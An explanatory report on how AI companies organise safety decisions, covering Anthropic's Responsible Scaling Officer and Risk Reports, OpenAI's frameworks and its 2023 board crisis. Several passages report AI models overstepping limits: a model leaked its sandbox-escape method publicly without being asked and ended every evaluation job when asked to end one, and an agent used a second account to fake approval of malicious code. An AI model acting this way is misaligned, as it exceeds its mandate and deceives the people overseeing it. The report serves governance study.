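# Who decides on safety in an AI company: officers, boards, central command and market incentives

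## Four ways to organise safety decisions in an AI company

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before a lab trains a model further, lets its own staff use it or sells access to it, somebody has to judge whether the model could do severe harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the lab from going ahead. Many labs describe this process in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. Anthropic published the first in 2023 and promised in it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.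 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models, compares twelve such frameworks and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared features.

A written condition for halting a model works only if some person or group finds that the model meets it, and then stands by that finding against colleagues who may have spent months and a great deal of money on the model. Companies can give that job to one responsible officer, a collective safety board or a single chain of command, or they can try to steer the decision with market-like incentives.

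### The decisions, and one model followed through them

The decisions are whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let staff use the model inside the company (internal deployment), whether and to whom to release it, when to pause, and how much money and computing power to give safety work. Without computing power, a safety team cannot run the tests needed to justify a refusal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for Claude Mythos Preview, traces the model from training to a restricted release. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Staff could use earlier models as soon as tests during training showed they were ready, including in coding tools that act with little supervision. This time, the company limited access to a small group for 24 hours while researchers and security specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. For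 example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before the company lifted the restriction, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The check missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on public websites. On another occasion a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, and it ended every similar job running in the company. Anthropic concluded that the model was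 taking reckless shortcuts to complete its assigned tasks, and that the risk was manageable. It also admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It explained that automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, the worst actions were rare, a small test group could not reproduce the variety of real use, and a 24-hour limit drew attention to blatant failures. People at the company had the power to block internal deployment, but they lacked the evidence that would have given them a reason to use it.

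The next point at which Anthropic could stop the model was release. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Its own safety framework did not require this, and the company judged that catastrophic risk remained low by the framework's measures. The most consequential decision to hold the model back was therefore discretionary, and other executives working under the same rules could have released it. A company can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model describes its release in June 2026 in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

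Internal deployment gets less outside attention than release, though it comes first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect labs to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, because their own researchers are the scarcest labour they can automate. If such a system covertly pursued goals of its own, it could do so while helping to build its successor. They found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. This has since partly changed. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly higher risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. Still, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk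 Management* (2026) concludes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

A company can also halt training, as OpenAI did in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to decide on safeguards during training rather than waiting until release. There had also been a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended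 for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

OpenAI also described a much faster kind of stop. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and someone had to approve that use too.

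### What a chief executive, a board and a committee can do

The chief executive runs the company from day to day, which includes hiring and dismissing staff (including safety staff), allocating money and computing power, and ordering or cancelling releases. This authority comes from the board of directors. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board directs the company's business and delegates the running of it. Directors act by vote, so no director can give orders alone. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

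A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board gives a particular job and whatever powers it chooses. One committee may only read reports and advise, while another, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can stop a release. The full board can usually change the committee's members or remit. A staff committee is different, even if it has a similar name, because its members work for the chief executive.

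On paper, then, the board outranks everyone. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that this authority depends heavily on information, because non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive, which is hard to do even in a crisis and close to useless for settling whether one model needs two more weeks of testing. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, recalls that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and that within days Altman was back and the board was on its way out.

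### The four designs

The first design is a responsible officer, a named person who answers for safety and must approve certain decisions. The argument for it is that it makes blame clear, because a sole signatory knows they will be held responsible, while each of several signatories can assume that another has checked the details. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the main example among AI labs. The weakness is that the officer oversees only one function, and whoever runs the company usually controls the officer's budget, staff and career.

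A safety board decides or reviews collectively. One argument for a board, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, is that a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If each of five members judges a release correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five rely on the same briefing from the team that built the model, they will tend to make the same mistake, and most of the gain disappears. A board is also harder to pressure than one person, since anyone who wants a different answer has to win over or remove a majority. However, a board takes longer to convene, and it brings back the problem of assigning blame that a single officer was meant to solve.

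Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was rewriting this framework. Stix and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for internal deployment, in which a board oversees a technical team.

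Central command puts one person in charge of both production and safety, with a single chain of authority below. Its advocates usually have the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme in mind. The attractions of this structure are speed and coherence, because departments don't have to negotiate over whether to release a product or wait. The person who sets the schedule is also responsible for any accident.

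Central command differs from giving a responsible officer more power. An officer who refuses a release is refusing somebody else, usually the chief executive, whereas under central command the head who wants the model finished is also the person who has to stop it. Safety then depends on that person's judgement and technical understanding, and on whoever can remove them. A forceful chief executive is not enough to create central command. If the chief executive leaves safety to an adviser and overrules the adviser when it suits, the company has an officer design with a weak officer.

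The last design, a market, guides decisions through prices, budgets, bets, pay, insurance or competing verifiers instead of orders. The classic argument for markets is the economist Friedrich Hayek's, from 1945. He wrote that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that prices combine it without anyone having to collect it. Knowledge in a lab is scattered too. An engineer who knows that a test was rushed may never attend the release meeting, but could bet in an internal market that the model will cause an incident.

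Prices affect teams in a similar way. For example, if each OpenAI research team had to cover the 20% monitoring overhead from its own computing allowance, it would have a reason to design experiments that need less monitoring. It would also have a reason to describe its experiments as harmless. This is a persistent problem with using prices, because people respond to what the company measures. A market also has no built-in way to halt work unless the company adds a rule. One such rule is a risk budget, which sets a fixed amount of permitted risk and blocks further launches once teams have used it up.

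### Three lines: who takes the risk, who challenges it, who checks

Banks and most listed companies divide risk work into three lines: those who take risks, those who advise and challenge them, and those who audit both. This division is compatible with all four designs.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model. The first line is the research and product teams, who built the model, run the early tests and fit the filters that block dangerous requests. They remain responsible for the risk. The second line is safety, security and compliance staff, who help the first line but also argue with it. They might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of the model, or whether the filters still work when a user splits a request into harmless-looking parts. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the tests measure what the company thinks they measure, and whether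 the second line's objections reached the person who decided. Internal audit does not vote on the release, and it reports to the board of directors, not to management.

Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. In the Mythos Preview case, a useful audit would have found that the 24-hour check barely tested long working sessions. Anthropic concluded this in its own retrospective, after the incidents.

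The lines easily overlap. A safety adviser sits in the second line, but an officer who must sign off on a release helps make the decision, so someone else should check that officer's work. Central command deliberately merges the first two lines, leaving auditors and outside inspectors as the only separate check.

### Five tests for any design

The same questions apply to a bank's risk officer, an admiral and a committee of directors:

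1. Does the decider get the information?
2. Does the decider have the authority to stop the thing in question?
3. Is the decider independent of those who gain from going ahead?
4. Can the decider act in time?
5. Does the decider answer to someone afterwards?

Information comes first because Mythos Preview shows a gate failing on that ground alone. It is also where part-time directors are weakest.

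Authority means a veto, the power to stop a decision that others want. OpenAI's staff group can only advise, since leadership may reject its recommendations. The scope of a veto also matters, because a veto over release is little help if the danger arises during training or internal use. Authority to stop also differs from a duty to stop. Anthropic's first framework required the company to pause in defined circumstances. In the current one, Anthropic pledges to delay where it clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model. Anthropic (2026) adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though the value of that freedom depends on the people who hold it.

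Caputo judges the independence of safety staff by asking who appoints them, who can remove them and who pays for their work. The model is the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, whom a president can dismiss only for cause, and whose money does not come from Congress. OpenAI's staff group did badly by that standard in 2024. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year and nothing protected members from removal. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments and that the company set aside funds that do not depend on its growth, but concedes that this would create friction and slow decisions. Independent staff can also hear less of what the builders know, because they keep their distance from them.

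A board of directors cannot meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for clearing an alarm, but a slow body like this can set the rule in advance and leave others to carry it out. Under OpenAI's procedure, the activity stops unless staff can show that the alarm was false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on staff.

The fifth test is what happens after the results of a decision are known. When Anthropic starts using certain internal models between its regular risk reports, its policy requires the next report to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has emerged since. Publication exposes the reasoning to criticism, but whether the criticism has consequences for the decision-maker depends on who can cut that person's pay, narrow their remit or dismiss them.

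## One responsible officer: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has kept it through every rewrite since. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held it first. Another co-founder, the chief science officer Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. It is less clear who holds the post now, which is a slight problem because the main attraction of having one responsible officer is that everyone knows whom to hold responsible. When outside researchers reported in November 2026 on how fast Anthropic's development was speeding up, McCandlish replied publicly. His statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid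 Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that he led much of the company's safety work and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy, but did not mention the officer's title.

### What the officer does

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It still seemed to be the latest in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no entry on Anthropic's policy page newer than an August risk report. In this version, Anthropic defines the officer as a designated member of staff responsible for implementing the policy, and lists six duties. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, including making sure the work has enough resources, and must deal with staff reports of possible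 breaches. Finally, the officer makes judgement calls when the policy's meaning is in doubt and proposes changes to it as needed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer helps to write the rules, interprets them, applies them and hears complaints about them, which is a lot to put in one job.

The officer shares some of these duties with the chief executive and the board of directors. The chief executive and the officer jointly propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The chief executive and the officer also decide together on each Risk Report, the periodic document in which Anthropic sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If both must approve, each has a veto, but the chief executive also runs the company, and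 Anthropic has not specified in the policy what happens when the two disagree.

### What the officer enforces

Anthropic has kept the title of Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023 but has changed the rules the officer enforces. The first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched a level of capability with the safeguards it required. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. This gave the officer a definite test for whether work had to stop, based on whether the safeguards were ready.

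Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, gave the officer more duties and more written evidence to work from. Staff now had to collect the evidence for a decision in Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, and to seek internal criticism and outside expert advice on them. They also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, where Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance. This approach is more flexible, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the case. The policy still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By version 2.2, however, if a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, before they were ready, the company would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

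Anthropic dropped other promises more quietly. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It removed this promise in version 2.1 of its policy in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the main version history did not mention the change, which appeared only in a linked document comparing the texts. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did not contain the detailed "warning sign" tests that the original promise had covered.

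In February 2026, version 3.0 ended the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the others to set the pace. Kaplan, who took over enforcement of the old rule in 2024, defended its removal. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

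Three commitments tied to competitors replaced it. The first applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their overall safety and delay until it does. The third applies when a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily a delay. All three depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. In the most likely case, where rivals are close and their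 safeguards are weak or unknown, none of the three requires Anthropic to stop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he credited the company with admitting it in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change from inside Anthropic, thought the mistake had been making such specific commitments. Whoever is right, an officer who wanted to stop a model could cite a rule under the old policy, but now usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefit. In a second post, Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy rests on trust, since its main standard is a "strong argument" and Anthropic can change the text at any time. He thought only a few of its commitments matter, including the points at which executives, the board and the Trust can refuse.

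Later updates have mostly changed who sees which information and where the thresholds lie. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, which affected the August report.

### One Risk Report, from draft to outside review

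Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report published on 14 August 2026 describes the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap that version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy allows.

The company's specialists first assess each threat and write the draft. They must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify it. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

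The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the assessment, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. So the board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it.

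An exception applies to what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A second check is sensible here because a company in a race can always make this argument. However, Anthropic has not assigned anyone outside the normal process to judge whether the argument's role was "major".

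At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. Until version 3.4 of the policy, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text, but Anthropic decided that some information relevant to risk was too sensitive to share so widely. The public gets a redacted version, and the company must disclose that each cut exists. Employees can therefore compare the public version with their own and object if it leaves out too much.

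Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one. It must also do so if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that the redactions prevent this. Reviewers must then receive a nearly unredacted copy within a week of the board and the Trust receiving the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not promise this.

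Anthropic did not think its July models crossed the threshold, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger study with access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is met if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

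The wording of the threshold matters when a result is this close. A week before the coverage date, version 3.4 specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had proved hard to define. That may well be right, but the chief executive and the officer, who propose such changes under the policy's procedure, also approve the report that applies them.

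METR had been more critical of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When it published the review in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The normal process had passed the report despite this gap in its reasoning. The outside reviewers had no power to hold anything back, and the report had already been public for months when their review appeared.

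### Reports of noncompliance

Staff who think the company is breaking the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the findings and protect the person who reported. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones. Anthropic also tells the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

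In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version of its separate noncompliance policy, which it had used internally since February. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because the company's policy depends on judgement calls, so an employee may be unsure whether there is a breach to report.

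The governance chapter guarantees that someone on the board will receive complaints about the officer, but it makes no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, even though he approves the same decisions. The board would still learn of those complaints in the quarterly summary.

Anthropic also regularly reviews its overall conduct internally, and roughly once a year it commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside check covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the officer signed every report on time without considering whether the officer should have signed them.

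### Decisions and breaches on record

Public accounts of particular decisions rarely show what the officer personally did. Accounts of the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 come closest. Kaplan, seven months into the post, publicly explained that the company was adding protections because its modelling suggested that a novice might be able to make something like COVID with the model's help. The added protections were in line with the policy, but it is not known how far the decision was Kaplan's own.

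The 2024 review of the policy's first year found small breaches. One round of tests was three days late. Testers had replaced some of the specified tasks with others they thought better, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one domain had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the breaches posed minimal risk at most. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy. For instance, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but people can comply more easily with rules when they can also propose changes to them.

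The August 2026 report described a much larger failure, which the Russian technology site iXBT covered in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors used these platforms, in 133 million conversations. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached any monitoring system. A later search of the raw transcripts found 1,197 suspicious ones, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, but no clear case of malicious use. The company acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

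The February Risk Report came out during those eleven months and did not identify the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so its approval rested on a false picture of the safeguards. A second signature does not protect against this, because the officer and the chief executive read the same report. It might have helped to have someone whose job was to check whether the filters were running everywhere they should have been.

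Anthropic made a more cautious decision in the same August report, raising its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to a post on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), the main reason was an incident in which an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to fake approval of the change. Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower one. The policy requires the officer and the chief executive to approve such an assessment, so in at least this case they accepted more caution than the argument required.

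In November 2026 the company announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It is not obvious which duties follow when the company has met the threshold but, in its own view, has no model that does. Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only for a report that covers a highly capable model, whereas the first of the competitor commitments also applies to one that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Interpreting the policy is the officer's job, so decisions on questions like this would show how independent the officer is.

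On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced its largest delay so far. The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had pushed back full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. From now on it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's assurance that no security incident caused the training delay, and does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic does hold models back, but the training delay is better evidence of what its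 chief executive wants than of what an officer could impose on a chief executive who disagreed.

### Could the officer refuse?

Anthropic's governance chapter does not set a fixed term for the officer, require the board or the Trust to approve the appointment, or protect the officer from removal. Because the officer is a member of staff, the chief executive can presumably dismiss them. An officer who refused to approve a model could soon be replaced by someone willing to approve it. The board could object, but the policy does not require anyone to tell the board why the officer left.

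Anthropic sets much stricter conditions for its outside reviewers than for the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a co-founder could hardly meet them. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They should also have incentives to be candid, and the Trust must approve them.

Choosing an insider has advantages. A chief science officer understands the models well enough to notice when a test is weak, and a co-founder is harder to dismiss than a compliance manager. But Kaplan and McCandlish both held senior technical posts while serving as the officer, so they reviewed work for which they shared responsibility. Someone who has spent a year arguing for a training method is badly placed to decide that the resulting model is too dangerous to use. AI Productivity reported in 2024 that Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible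 scaling. That person could take over much of the daily work, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as the officer kept the final say.

The officer's place in the three lines of defense is also unclear. Approving models is first-line work, while overseeing the policy and investigating breaches belong to the second line, so an officer who does both has to challenge their own approvals. If the officer is a first-line executive, Anthropic needs a separate second line with its own access to the board. If the officer is in the second line, it would be cleaner if someone else approved the models and the officer raised any objections.

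Relying on one person is also risky because the officer may be ill, overworked or wrong. Anthropic names no deputy in the policy, and the other signatory is the chief executive, who has the most to gain from going ahead.

### Would a veto lead to a weaker officer?

Giving the officer a stronger veto may change who gets the job. A chief executive who can decline the officer's advice risks little by appointing someone perceptive and stubborn. If the officer can block a release, that stubbornness could delay the release by months, which gives the chief executive a reason to prefer someone agreeable. The company may then end up with a veto that nobody uses and worse advice than before.

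To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sharp adviser recognises 80% of the models that should be held back, and the chief executive follows the advice half the time. The adviser then stops 40% of those models. An agreeable officer with a veto recognises only 50% and refuses 40% of the ones they recognise, which stops 20%. To stop more than the adviser, the officer would have to refuse more than 80% of the models they recognise.

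Chief executives are most likely to ignore advice when holding back would be expensive, for example when a rival is about to launch. If the chief executive follows the adviser only one time in ten in such cases, the adviser stops 8% of the dangerous models, and the agreeable officer does better. An adviser who is ignored may also resign, or stop hearing about problems because colleagues see no point in raising them. Written advice is more effective if it goes to people who can act on it. Anthropic sends internal feedback to the board and the Trust, but normally after the decision.

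The strength of the selection effect depends on what the chief executive wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies copy them once they start to lose candidates. A chief executive who believes this has a reason to appoint an officer with a reputation for refusing, because an obviously compliant one would not impress candidates. That reason weakens when a refusal would hurt the company more.

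The effect also depends on the chief executive, who is subject to the veto, choosing the officer who holds it. Board ratification of appointments, which Caputo proposes for OpenAI's safety group, would reduce the chief executive's control over that choice. At Anthropic, the Trust already approves outside reviewers and could approve the officer too, with a fixed term to prevent a quick replacement after a veto. The chief executive would then have to work with an officer they might not have picked, and colleagues might tell that officer less as a result.

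## Boards that can replace the chief executive: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the chief executive, whom the board of directors can vote to remove. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, and most of the directors who voted for it soon lost their own seats. Anthropic, whose seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, lets a trust choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

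### What OpenAI's board could lawfully do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to fund itself with donations. When these fell short, it created a for-profit company in which investors could earn a capped return. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes several layers of companies between the two, with the nonprofit's board as the final authority over all of them. Under this arrangement, which Altman had helped to design, the directors chose their own successors and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Investors also could not sue the directors for neglecting profit, because the directors owed them no duty to pursue it.

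In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders, a majority of four, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair of the board. In a public statement they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

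The new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to dismiss him. It criticised them for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

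### How the decision came undone

The directors controlled the company's legal entities, but most of its value lay in its researchers and in the money and computing power that Microsoft supplied. Over the weekend Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to rebuild OpenAI's work there. McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt many top researchers would have followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many of them held equity, and a planned share sale at a valuation above $80 billion would have let them turn some of it into cash. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

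Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat, while D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft then got a non-voting seat, which it has since given up.

None of the groups that reversed the decision had a vote on it, but they could all leave or withhold money. By Monday the directors had to choose between giving in and keeping control of a nonprofit with hardly any staff. If they had refused to give in, mostly the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, under a board with no special duty to humanity. A director who cared only about safety might therefore have given in too.

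The directors' secrecy made their position worse. Toner said on a TED podcast in 2024 that they had feared Altman would do everything possible to undermine them if he learned of the plan. The fear was reasonable, but keeping the plan secret meant they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the decision. Employees heard a vague accusation from directors many of them barely knew, and they could have lost a great deal of money by accepting it.

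### What the old directors had not been told

More evidence about the dispute came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, former directors testified that Altman had not been truthful with them, according to *Live updates* from KTVU, a local television station.

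Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to Altman in cross-examination that Sutskever had told the board of "a pattern of lying" and that McCauley had described a toxic culture of lying. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's side also cited testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake.

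The complaints most relevant to release decisions concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models before launch. The panel was separate from both companies' boards of directors. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes two disputes about it. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Murati that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo could skip the panel. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

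Accounts differ on who was to blame for a launch in India at around the same time. Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine there, using an early form of GPT-4, before the panel had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the panel did nothing to prevent a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the panel had not approved the test beforehand.

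In Hagey's account, the outside directors learned of the missed review only when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Not telling the board is a more serious charge against Altman and harder to prove, because it depends on what the two executives knew at the time and whether they thought the directors needed to hear it.

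At the trial, Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board. He called the episode a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion, and expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings. The WilmerHale review also supports OpenAI's case, as it found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. Altman also told the court that if OpenAI decides for safety reasons not to commercialise some of its research, Microsoft cannot commercialise it either. Such a right is useful, but the Indian test had gone ahead despite the two companies' joint review procedure.

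On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the old board. Musk announced an appeal.

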